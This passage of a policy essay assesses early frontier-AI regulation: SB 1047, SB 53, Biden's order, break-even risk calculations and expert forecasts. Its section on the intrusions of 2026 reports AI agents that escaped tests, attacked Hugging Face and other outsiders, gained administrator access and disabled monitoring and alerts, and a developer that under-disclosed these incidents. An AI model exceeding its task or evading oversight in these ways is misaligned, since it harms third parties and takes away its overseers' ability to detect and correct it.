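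The escalation argument is strongest against rules meant to keep a capability scarce. It gives little reason to oppose reports or audits, which can be useful even after the capability has spread. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves include transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers among the measures both sides could support.

### What the rules would have brought

Biden's order was meant to give officials information, some of it unrelated to catastrophes. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked about dangerous capabilities, but it also wanted to know how many American companies were building advanced models, whether those models were reliable enough for military equipment and how well they resisted attack. Officials could then decide whether the industry needed encouragement. Those answers would have been useful even if every model was harmless. However, the bureau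 had a legal reason to emphasise these questions, since the Defense Production Act let it collect information for national defence.

The bureau did collect some of this information through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. But the law kept the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether they changed any decision. The quarterly system was still a proposal when President Trump rescinded the order a year later. Officials would also have learned little from it if the lower end of the bureau's estimate was right and no company had crossed the threshold. Experience with the order therefore provides very little evidence of either cost or benefit.

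Required tests could also have given researchers practice. The early experiments on AI and biological weapons had small samples and disputed scoring, and researchers are better off discovering such faults with a weak model than with a dangerous one. The leading laboratories were already paying for tests like these, though, so a legal duty would have made the most difference at companies that did little testing. Test records like those SB 1047 would have required might also have settled some of the arguments about what GPT-4 could do.

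The European Union now requires providers of the models trained with the most computing power to evaluate them, but for the first year, until August 2026, the Commission could not fine companies that ignored the requirement. A few weeks of enforcement can't show whether the evaluations are worth what providers spend on them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a better example of what a light rule can do. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. The July 2025 version would also have prohibited materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company was following its own plan, with penalties of up to $10 million. A published framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, and a law against misleading statements gives the company a reason to make the two match. But the company writes the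 plan and can promise very little. The final law also dropped the audits. In 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for outside evaluators, but CalMatters reports that neither requires companies to use them. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far only promised to accept outside monitoring.

SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers or violations. Most of the cost should fall on employers who punish people for speaking up, although the state has to investigate complaints. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations could not estimate the cost of those investigations and called it "potentially significant". The version of the bill it examined did not require the first public summary of whistleblower and incident reports until January 2027. Without such a summary, the public cannot see how often employees have used the law or what officials have learned from their reports.

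The duty to report accidents has disappointed many of the law's supporters. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, 2025). A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a separate analysis by the California Legislature (2025). These deadlines are demanding, but the definition of an incident is narrow. CalMatters describes it as limited to deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law's threshold for catastrophe is 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, which the hackings by AI agents in 2026 did not reach, with a separate category for chemical and biological weapons.

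SB 1047 had a wider definition and would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including cases in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. Legislators made SB 53 easier to comply with by requiring less, so the state had no right to a report when an unusually informative accident occurred. A critic can reply that the public found out about the hackings anyway, but that was fortunate, and a reporting duty exists for cases in which a company would prefer to say nothing.

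Newsom has asked state agencies to recommend, by 16 November 2026, how to extend the duty to incidents in which developers lose control of a system. He also wants advice on outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks and a shutdown requirement. In 2024 he vetoed versions of several of these measures. His change of mind suggests that he now thinks a transparency law is not enough, but it doesn't prove that the measures would have been worth their cost then, when the models were weaker.

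### Where the cost premise holds

The argument that the rules would have been too burdensome is strongest against a licensing requirement for models at the level of Llama 2. Thousands of people were already working with such models, and some of them would have needed official permission to continue or to publish an improvement. Officials could have learned most of what they wanted from a reporting rule, with a small fraction of the burden, so the other benefits of licensing would hardly have made up for the delay and lost research.

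The premise fits Biden's order badly. A few hundred hours a year is a trivial expense for a company that trains frontier models, though a critic can fairly say that nobody has shown what the order achieved. Whistleblower protection and published safety plans also cost a responsible company little.

SB 1047 is harder to assess because its burden would have varied so much between developers. OpenAI already tested its models for months and kept the weights private, so it would mainly have paid for audits, lawyers and record-keeping. A company that planned to publish the weights of a model above the threshold would have faced a legal risk that might have stopped the release. The heaviest burden would therefore have fallen on open-weight models larger than any released in 2023.

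## The reply that the rules were aimed at later models

Supporters of the early rules can grant that the 2023-generation models were harmless and still reject the critics' conclusion. They say they were writing rules for the models that would come next, so they expected GPT-4 and Llama 2 to have a good record. This reply denies step 4 of the argument, that the rules would have brought too little benefit to justify their burden, by claiming that most of the benefit would have come later. The reply succeeds only if supporters had this aim at the time and the later models are dangerous enough to need such rules.

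### What supporters said at the time

In a 2023 online exchange with the Center for AI Policy, a critic complained that the group's limit of 70 percent on the MMLU test was roughly the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The critic wrote that GPT-3.5 was "very far from posing a risk of catastrophe". The group's representative did not dispute this, but replied that the limit gave the government the ability to say no and was "deliberately set well before catastrophe".

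Thomas Larsen, the group's executive director, told the National AI Advisory Committee that October that there was "a significant chance" that AI systems would pose significant threats to national security in the next 3 to 10 years (Larsen, 2023). He acknowledged that past predictions about AI had been wrong in both directions. He based his case on the more modest claim that nobody should be highly confident that smarter-than-human AI was far away.

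Larsen also wrote that the compute used to train advanced systems had been growing about 4.2 times a year. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the frontier would have passed 10²⁶, the threshold in Biden's order and SB 1047, after

ln 5 ÷ ln 4.2 ≈ 1.1 years.

After three years it would have reached 74 times GPT-4's figure. Anyone who believed the trend would therefore have expected the American threshold to exclude GPT-4 but cover its successors soon afterwards.

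The record of SB 1047 is similar. An early version, quoted in KQED's *California lawmakers take on AI regulation with a host of bills*, included a warning about "future development in artificial intelligence". POLITICO reported that the models the bill would apply to did not exist yet but could within a year. Senator Wiener told POLITICO that he wanted to act before it was too late, which he thought lawmakers had failed to do with social media. California Assembly committee staff wrote in June 2024 that the bill dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". When the bill went to the governor, Wiener praised the Legislature for "working proactively", according to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

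Some opponents read the bill the same way. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) conceded that the bill "would not ban any existing open-source model" but predicted that it would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier. This concession is better evidence than anything Wiener said, because the coalition would have gained by claiming that the bill threatened models people already used.

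Other statements fit the reply less well. In the same letter that put the threat 3 to 10 years away, Larsen wrote that early signs of dangerous capabilities were already appearing in biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored SB 1047, argued in CalMatters' *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point* that AI-made bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure were "real possibilities that demand immediate attention". After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted him as saying that AI companies themselves acknowledged that the risks of their models were "real and rapidly increasing".

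None of the three said that an existing model could cause a catastrophe, and a growing risk may deserve attention while it is still small. But a legislator who heard only these phrases could easily have thought that existing models were already dangerous. Supporters who now say they always meant later models are right about the design of SB 1047, though some of their publicity was less precise about this.

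The reply fits some other proposals badly. Jeffrey Ladish wanted the government to stop the release of Llama 2, and the Center for AI Safety's suggested thresholds would have covered even GPT-3. One can defend these positions as a way to establish a principle early, but they would have burdened models that already existed or soon would.

### Reasons to set a limit early

A limit set well below the danger point deliberately covers harmless models, so its supporters have to explain why they would not set it higher. One reason is that nobody knows where the danger point is. If officials set the limit at their best guess, the true danger point is as likely to be below it as above it.

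Suppose, as an invented example, that experts guess the first dangerous models will take 10²⁷ operations to train, and see about a two-thirds chance that the true figure is within a factor of ten of this. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a limit of 10²⁷ has a 50 percent chance of missing the first dangerous models. Lowering the limit to 10²⁶ reduces that chance to about 16 percent, and lowering it to 10²⁵ reduces it to about 2 percent. A cautious rule-maker would therefore leave a wide margin. But if the experts' guess is right, a limit of 10²⁵ would also cover harmless models across a hundredfold range of compute.

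Open-weight models provide another reason, since nobody can recall the weights if someone discovers a danger after release. In 2023, the Center for AI Policy's representative went further, arguing that if governments ever tried to halt AI progress, people could continue from the best open model, so each improvement in open models would make a halt harder to enforce. That is a reason to restrict even a harmless open model, but it will persuade only people who think a worldwide halt may become necessary. The restriction would deprive everyone else of useful models for the sake of a policy that governments might never adopt.

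Laws and agencies also take time. Fifteen months passed between the veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 and the day SB 53 took effect in January 2026. At Larsen's growth rate, the compute behind frontier models would have increased sixfold in that time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the main requirements of a proposed federal framework depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist, and it expects creating them to be a "multi-year build". If that is right, a government that starts this work when the first dangerous model appears will have nobody qualified to inspect that model.

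This is a good argument for paying people to develop tests, and for a reporting rule that helps officials learn how the industry works. It is a much weaker argument for a licensing rule, because a government can train inspectors for years without forbidding anyone to release a model. Officials may struggle to learn much about private models, though, if companies have no duty to show them.

A state that waits to regulate may also lose the power to do so. Government Technology reported that Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation in June 2025, when California's expert working group published its final report on frontier AI. California still enacted SB 53 that September, but when the governor vetoed SB 1047, legislators could not have been sure the state would keep that power.

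The working group also argued for early attention in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), using the history of the internet to argue that early choices about technology and policy create lasting "path dependencies" that narrow what people can easily do later. Both supporters and critics of early rules can cite this, because a badly designed rule may last as long as a good one.

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities jumped suddenly. The California State Assembly (2025) quoted the report on this point in an analysis of SB 53.

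### The case for waiting

Critics answer that legislators could pass rules once evidence appeared, and that several legislatures did. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final report in June. According to *California takes another crack at regulating AI*, evidence mounted between the draft and the final report that newer models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Legislature then wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. California Assembly committee staff called the bill "light-touch" and narrower than SB 1047. Illinois and New York have passed similar laws.

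More rules followed in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for approving independent organisations that check AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. According to a review of the legislative session on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, California is the third state with such an auditing framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

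Waiting has advantages. If models had stopped improving after GPT-4, waiting would have saved California the expense of SB 1047. Legislators can also write better rules about events they have seen. When Newsom asked in 2026 how to define a reportable loss of control, his advisers had dozens of real cases to work from, while the drafters of SB 1047 had to imagine them. The drafters still did reasonably well, since their definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own.

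But the rules California passed after waiting were weaker or took effect later than this argument suggests. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. The law's narrow definition of an incident also left out the attack on Hugging Face. AB 1405's requirements for auditors start in 2029, three years after SB 1047's audits would have begun.

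The argument for waiting also depends on danger emerging gradually, through accidents small enough to survive. So far it has, and this is the critics' strongest point. The intrusions of 2026 gave legislators a warning while doing a tiny fraction of the harm a catastrophe would. But the next danger might not emerge the same way, and a biological attack in particular might give little warning. Legislators would also have to act on any warning before a more capable model appeared.

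### Capabilities of the later models

The first argument that later models are dangerous is that their developers have strengthened the safeguards on them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July OpenAI took a similar step for biological risks with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. Both companies took these steps as precautions, and neither said it had shown that its model crossed the threshold for dangerous capabilities.

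OpenAI went further the next year, when *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical" for cyber capabilities, the top level on its own scale. A company's rating of its own product is imperfect evidence, since a reputation for power may attract customers. But the rating also led OpenAI to limit who could use the model's full cyber abilities, which a company would be unlikely to do for publicity alone.

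Some outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that the institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The results show that Astra was able and inclined to exceed its instructions more often than Sol, but they don't estimate how often the public version would do so, because the targets were simulated and the safeguards were off.

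The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. In February 2026, Hong and co-authors reported a randomised laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted biological tasks with help from mid-2025 AI models or with the internet alone. The participants did the practical work, whereas the 2024 studies tested only written plans and answers. Of those with a model, 5.2 percent completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without one.

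If the two groups were about the same size, those percentages represent four people and five. With numbers this small, chance could have affected the result a lot. A standard calculation gives a range from about nine percentage points worse with a model to about six points better, so the models might have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. Still, the trial would probably have detected a large benefit to novices. Its models were about as old as the ones Anthropic and OpenAI had treated as possibly dangerous, which suggests that the companies were being cautious. The trial is weak evidence about the stronger models of late 2026, or about people who already have laboratory training.

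Newsom's September order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), mentions "multiple instances of apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons". It gives no details and does not claim that anyone succeeded or that a model helped. It does suggest that people have begun to try, which nobody had reported by early 2024.

### The intrusions of 2026

The most concrete evidence comes from AI agents that attacked outside organisations during their developers' tests. About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days in July 2026, according to a complaint that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but affected no other models, datasets or applications that customers use (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity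 failures* (2026)).

Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that its agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes attacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies. Anthropic's agents also escaped from tests and attacked outsiders.

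Bonta says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 cases are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). This defence of OpenAI is somewhat persuasive, but it also supports the view that the problem lies in the technology.

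As far as public accounts show, none of these events came near SB 1047's definition of critical harm. No report describes mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and five datasets fall far short of either. Someone who judges the later models only by whether they caused catastrophes can therefore extend the critics' second step to the end of 2026, at least provisionally.

The intrusions fit a warning from the early rules' supporters that models might evade human control. GPT-4 had shown little ability to act on its own when the Alignment Research Center tested it, but three years later agents were breaking into real organisations against their developers' wishes. The limited damage may reflect the agents' aims more than their abilities. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

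The later models give this reply considerable support on cyberattacks and loss of control, but much less on biological weapons. Larsen's forecast of a threat within 3 to 10 years cannot yet have failed, because its earliest date was October 2026.

### Newsom's order and what followed

In his order of 18 September 2026, Newsom sought recommendations on several measures from the bill he had vetoed. He also raised the newer idea of placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories. Senator Wiener told CalMatters he was glad that his 2024 framework was "still being used to guide policy in 2026".

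The Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations with advice from four outside experts, and Newsom released them on 18 November in an 85-page report. Some go further than SB 1047. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state itself set minimum safety standards and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The table compares the main provisions.

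| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety rules | The developer, under a duty of reasonable care | The developer | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Annual audit from 2026 | None required | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No duty | Same ability, plus state power to order a shutdown |
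| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 48 hours |

The report also recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose. Rif Saurous, who works for the auditing non-profit METR, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The proposals do not include a licensing rule for models, but the power to order a shutdown would give officials more direct control than anything in SB 1047.

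One proposal combines the arguments for acting early and for waiting. The state would gain the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor, but would use it only if the practice created a material risk of catastrophe. "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately," the agency wrote. Legislators would do the slow work in advance and leave the restriction until there was evidence for it. Campaigners want the limit at once, arguing in AI Special Session's *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety* that by the time the danger is clear it may be too late. The dispute over SB 1047 was the same, but about a less specific danger.

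None of the recommendations had become law by 2 December. In late November, Newsom said that a new administration would finish the work, but "five, six months later", and that acting within 30 days would be better (KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026)). He hoped for a special session of the Legislature, in which new laws could take effect immediately. The legislative expert Chris Micheli thought this unlikely because the new Legislature would meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, when the next governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office (KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026)).

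*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the report, and that Newsom planned an executive order to let agencies begin preparing for the bills before they passed. Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. If he does, California will have binding rules roughly like those in SB 1047 about three years after Newsom vetoed that bill. Critics of the bill can say that the state waited until it knew what it needed. Its supporters can reply that dangerous models arrived during those years, when the state lacked the audits and reports that might have prepared it for them.

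### Whether SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusions

Even if the later models are dangerous, SB 1047 might not have stopped the 2026 attacks. The models behind them were presumably large and expensive enough for the bill to cover. But the bill's central duty was to take reasonable care against critical harm, and an intrusion into five datasets was far less serious than that. A developer could have met this duty and still run a badly isolated test.

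The agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before OpenAI would have had to complete the bill's pre-release assessment. The bill also required security measures before training, but these were mainly meant to stop outsiders from stealing or misusing a model, whereas in July the model itself got out.

A required shutdown capability would have helped only if somebody at OpenAI had known there was something to shut down. Newsom's order says some agents worked "undetected for months", and Bonta's complaint says OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor might, however, have asked how the company would know when a shutdown was needed.

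It is uncertain how much an auditor would have asked. In August 2024, Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, discussed its final version with the podcast host Nathan Labenz in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. Calvin said that companies could choose their own auditors, and that the state's rules would cover how to conduct a fair audit without judging the merits of how companies developed their systems. Labenz described the bill's main effect as making companies write and publish safety plans, and supported it on that basis. An auditor could have found that OpenAI had broken a promise about containing agents, but only if its safety plan included one. The audits were to begin in 2026, so the first might not have been finished by July.

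Calvin also called the vagueness of "reasonable care" both a bug and a feature. Courts and companies would have learned what the standard required partly from official guidance on testing and security, which the state could have updated as agents improved. By 2026 that guidance might have covered how to isolate tests, or it might equally have concentrated on biological weapons, which worried most people more in 2024.

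California can punish some of this conduct without SB 1047. Bonta is suing under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and asks for $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation, plus court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. A first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. The state would need to prove 4,000 violations to obtain that much in civil penalties from one defendant under the unfair competition law. The larger penalty might have made OpenAI more careful, but to collect it the state would have had to show that the company had broken one of the bill's duties.

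The duty to report incidents had the best chance of making a difference. If OpenAI had recognised the alleged Australian intrusion in June as an incident under SB 1047's wider definition, it would have had 72 hours to report it. Officials could then have asked about the company's test environments before the agents reached Hugging Face in July. That would have required OpenAI to notice the intrusion promptly, its lawyers to agree that the law required a report, and the Attorney General's staff to respond within a few weeks.

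## The reply that harmlessness was known only afterwards

Supporters of the early rules have another reply, which doesn't depend on any later model being dangerous. Legislators and advocates could not know how the 2023-generation models would turn out when they drafted the rules, so supporters argue that critics should judge the rules by the evidence available at the time. In the same way, a family that insures its house against fire has not wasted the premium if the house never burns.

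This reply is compatible with the critics' first five steps. A rule might have covered GPT-4, cost a lot and prevented no harm, yet still have been sensible to propose. In that case the critics' sixth step, that the claim of urgency was mistaken, would not follow.

### Judging a decision before and after the event

An *ex ante* judgement of a decision uses only what the decision-makers knew at the time. An *ex post* judgement also uses what happened next. Suppose a $1 ticket pays $10 if a die lands on six. The ticket is worth about $1.67 on average, so buying it is a good decision ex ante, although five buyers in six will lose their dollar.

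People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to students, who understood that they had all the information the decision-maker had. The students still rated the thinking as better when the result was good, an error psychologists call outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found the same effect among 692 people online.

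Supporters of the rules can make this mistake too. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 don't show that Senator Wiener was right to propose SB 1047 in 2024, any more than GPT-4's good record shows that the EU was wrong to cover it. Whether either was right depends on the reasons they had at the time.

The comparison with insurance also makes the rules look a little better than it should. Insurance pays for the damage after a fire, whereas a safety rule tries to prevent it, so a sprinkler system is a closer match. Insurers also know roughly how often houses burn, but nobody had a comparable figure for AI catastrophes in 2023. That is a problem for the hindsight reply because not every precaution is worth taking.

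### How likely a catastrophe had to be

Suppose that a catastrophe has probability *p* and would do damage *L*. A rule costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk. On average the rule prevents a loss of p × r × L, and it breaks even when that equals its cost:

p × r × L = C, so p = C ÷ (r × L).

Take an invented rule that costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by a fifth. It breaks even at

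$100 million ÷ (0.2 × $10 billion) = 0.05,

or a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. If the loss would be $1 trillion, the rule breaks even at 0.05 percent, which is one chance in 2,000. The table gives the break-even probability for three sizes of loss, and for a rule that removes much less of the risk.

| Loss from the catastrophe | Rule removes a fifth of the risk | Rule removes a hundredth of the risk |
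|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 100% | Never breaks even |
| $10 billion | 5% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 0.05% | 1% |

A rule that cost $100 million could hardly pay for itself by preventing one catastrophe at SB 1047's minimum of $500 million, so its supporters would have to have in mind a much larger catastrophe, or deaths they value separately.

The share of the risk that a rule removes, *r*, matters as much as the probability of catastrophe and is at least as uncertain. SB 1047, for instance, might have done little to prevent the intrusions of 2026. If 1a3orn is right that banning open-weight models would have set back safety research, a ban might have increased the risk. Then *r* would be negative, and no probability of catastrophe could justify the ban.

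A cheap rule can be justified by a much smaller risk of catastrophe than an expensive one. The Commerce Department's estimate of the work involved in Biden's reporting rule implied a cost of about $2.5 million a year. If such a rule removed a hundredth of the yearly risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would break even when that risk was 0.025 percent. If the reported information was worth $2.5 million a year to the government for other reasons, the rule would break even with no risk of catastrophe.

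"Nobody knew" is therefore not enough to justify a rule. Its supporters need some reason to think the probability of harm was above the break-even point, which may be high for an expensive rule.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later proposed the normal-technology view, deny that anyone can supply such a number for the gravest risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic and that none of them works for existential risk, by which they mainly meant human extinction caused by AI.

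The usual way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, called a reference class, as a car insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI has no useful reference class, because we can't infer from the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts this way, by combining the recorded frequency of small impacts with the physics of large ones. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and government, for which there is no such theory.

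That leaves personal judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. A quarter of these experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Among "superforecasters", people with training and a good record in predicting world events, the median was 0.38 percent.

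A good forecasting record on other questions can't show that somebody is right about very rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring method it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better, and under another method about a trillion.

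They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. They warn against a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. The break-even probability falls towards zero as the loss grows, so someone who treats extinction as an unlimited loss can justify any cost with any probability above zero.

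Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if existential risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase that risk. One reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also thought that policies should help if the risk turned out to be high, a test that Narayanan and Kapoor had not set.

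The blogger Scott Alexander had made a related point in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody could foresee the effects of the printing press, that extinction was only one of many distant possibilities, and that society should "take the plunge". Alexander replied that ignorance is no reason to expect a good outcome. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, the lack of precedent would not reassure anyone. He argued that people who cannot prove something either way still have to make a best guess, and that Cowen had not offered one.

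That reply works well against Cowen but less well against Narayanan and Kapoor. They were asking what a government may impose on people who don't share its guess, and never claimed that everything would be fine. Alexander's own method also shows how little some guesses are worth. He wrote that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. By that rule, the starship has a 50 percent chance each of killing everyone, bringing gifts and being empty, which cannot all be right.

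A better answer is that the early rules did not depend on the probability of extinction. SB 1047 addressed less extreme disasters, and some harms of that kind have precedents. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention computer worms that did billions of dollars of damage. Researchers can also break a narrower risk into parts and test some of them, as RAND and OpenAI did when they measured how much a chatbot helped people plan a biological attack. The result is still uncertain, but it is based on more than intuition.

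A decision also does not always need an exact probability. The two median forecasts in the tournament differed by a factor of eight, but both were between 0.05 and 5 percent. If they had been estimates of the right event, both groups would have favoured the hypothetical $100 million rule if the possible loss were $1 trillion and opposed it if the loss were $10 billion. But the forecasts covered every AI system that anyone might build by 2100, so they are almost no evidence of the risk from GPT-4.

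Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against burdensome rules whose supporters rely on the chance of extinction. It has little force against a light reporting rule, which is close to the kind of policy they recommend. Licensing is in between. Its supporters could appeal to narrower risks, but they would also have to show that licensing would reduce those risks more than lighter measures would, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

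### What people knew in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) gave the best statement of the uncertainty at the time. Its two dozen contributors included several from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper described an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities can appear without warning and developers may fail to notice them.

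A model's average performance tends to improve smoothly as developers train it with more compute and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, had sometimes appeared suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers disputed whether these jumps were real. Even without such jumps, nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform.

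A model can also become more capable after release. Users found that telling a model to think step by step improved its answers to hard problems. Others connected models to calculators and search engines, or fine-tuned them on specialised data. Faults can also stay hidden for years. Long after GPT-3's release, a user discovered that the word "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A developer who discovers a danger late may be unable to withdraw the model. Meta gave researchers the weights of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on public websites.

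These were good reasons to doubt that a few months of testing could establish a model's limits. But Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use "do not yet appear to possess" capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. They thought regulators should assume that the next generation might have them, and suggested 10²⁶ operations as one way to identify it. Biden's order adopted that figure three months later.

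Some critics were confident about existing models from the start. In the 2023 discussion of the Center for AI Policy's proposals, one participant called existing and imminent models "trivially knowable as non-threatening at an existential level". The participant argued that language models could not pursue goals or make plans, and that giving them this ability would take an obvious technological turning point. 1a3orn wrote in the same thread that no story he had read about a language model taking over the world made sense to him.

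Both were right about the models of 2023, and saying so beforehand deserves more credit than saying it now. The first critic's reasoning has held up less well. By 2026 AI agents could coordinate an attack on a company, and it is debatable whether any single turning point had given legislators a clear signal. The critic also argued only about extinction, not about whether a person might use GPT-4 to help with an attack that killed thousands.

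Advocates of regulation such as the Center for AI Policy's representative agreed about the weaker models, though the representative added that models better than Llama 2 might plausibly be "bootstrapped into something dangerous". Another participant, more worried than most, thought it quite plausible, "say 5%", that models with 1,000 times the training compute of GPT-3.5 would pose a risk of catastrophe.

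That estimate gives the hindsight reply only limited support. If GPT-3.5 took about as much compute as GPT-3, the participant was describing models trained with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, well above anything released in 2023. The 5 percent is also the chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model might not cause a catastrophe. If it had, say, a one-in-ten chance of causing one, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.5 percent. For the $100 million rule, that is ten times the break-even point when the loss is $1 trillion, and a tenth of the break-even point when the loss is $10 billion.

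The evidence was better for Llama 2 than for any frontier model. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, which the public had been using in ChatGPT for eight months. Fine-tuning Llama 2 might have revealed something new, but GPT-4 was already available and clearly more capable, and OpenAI's testers had found much of GPT-4's advice on weapons too vague to use. Supporters of licensing models at Llama 2's level could not plausibly say that nobody had any idea what such models could do.

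GPT-4's risks were more uncertain because it was new, OpenAI had not published its size or training methods, and the controlled experiments on biological attacks did not appear until January 2024. The risks of its immediate successors were even more uncertain because nobody had tested those models. The hindsight reply is therefore reasonably strong as a defense of a rule that covered GPT-4 and its immediate successors, if the rule was not too expensive, but weak as a defense of a licensing rule that would have covered models like Llama 2.

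The reply is also stronger for earlier proposals. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter eight days after GPT-4's release, when outsiders knew very little about the model. By the time California's legislators passed SB 1047 in August 2024, people had used GPT-4 for 17 months and researchers had published the first trials. Supporters of the bill could not have argued that too little was known about GPT-4, but they did not need to, because the bill did not cover it.

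### Using both replies together

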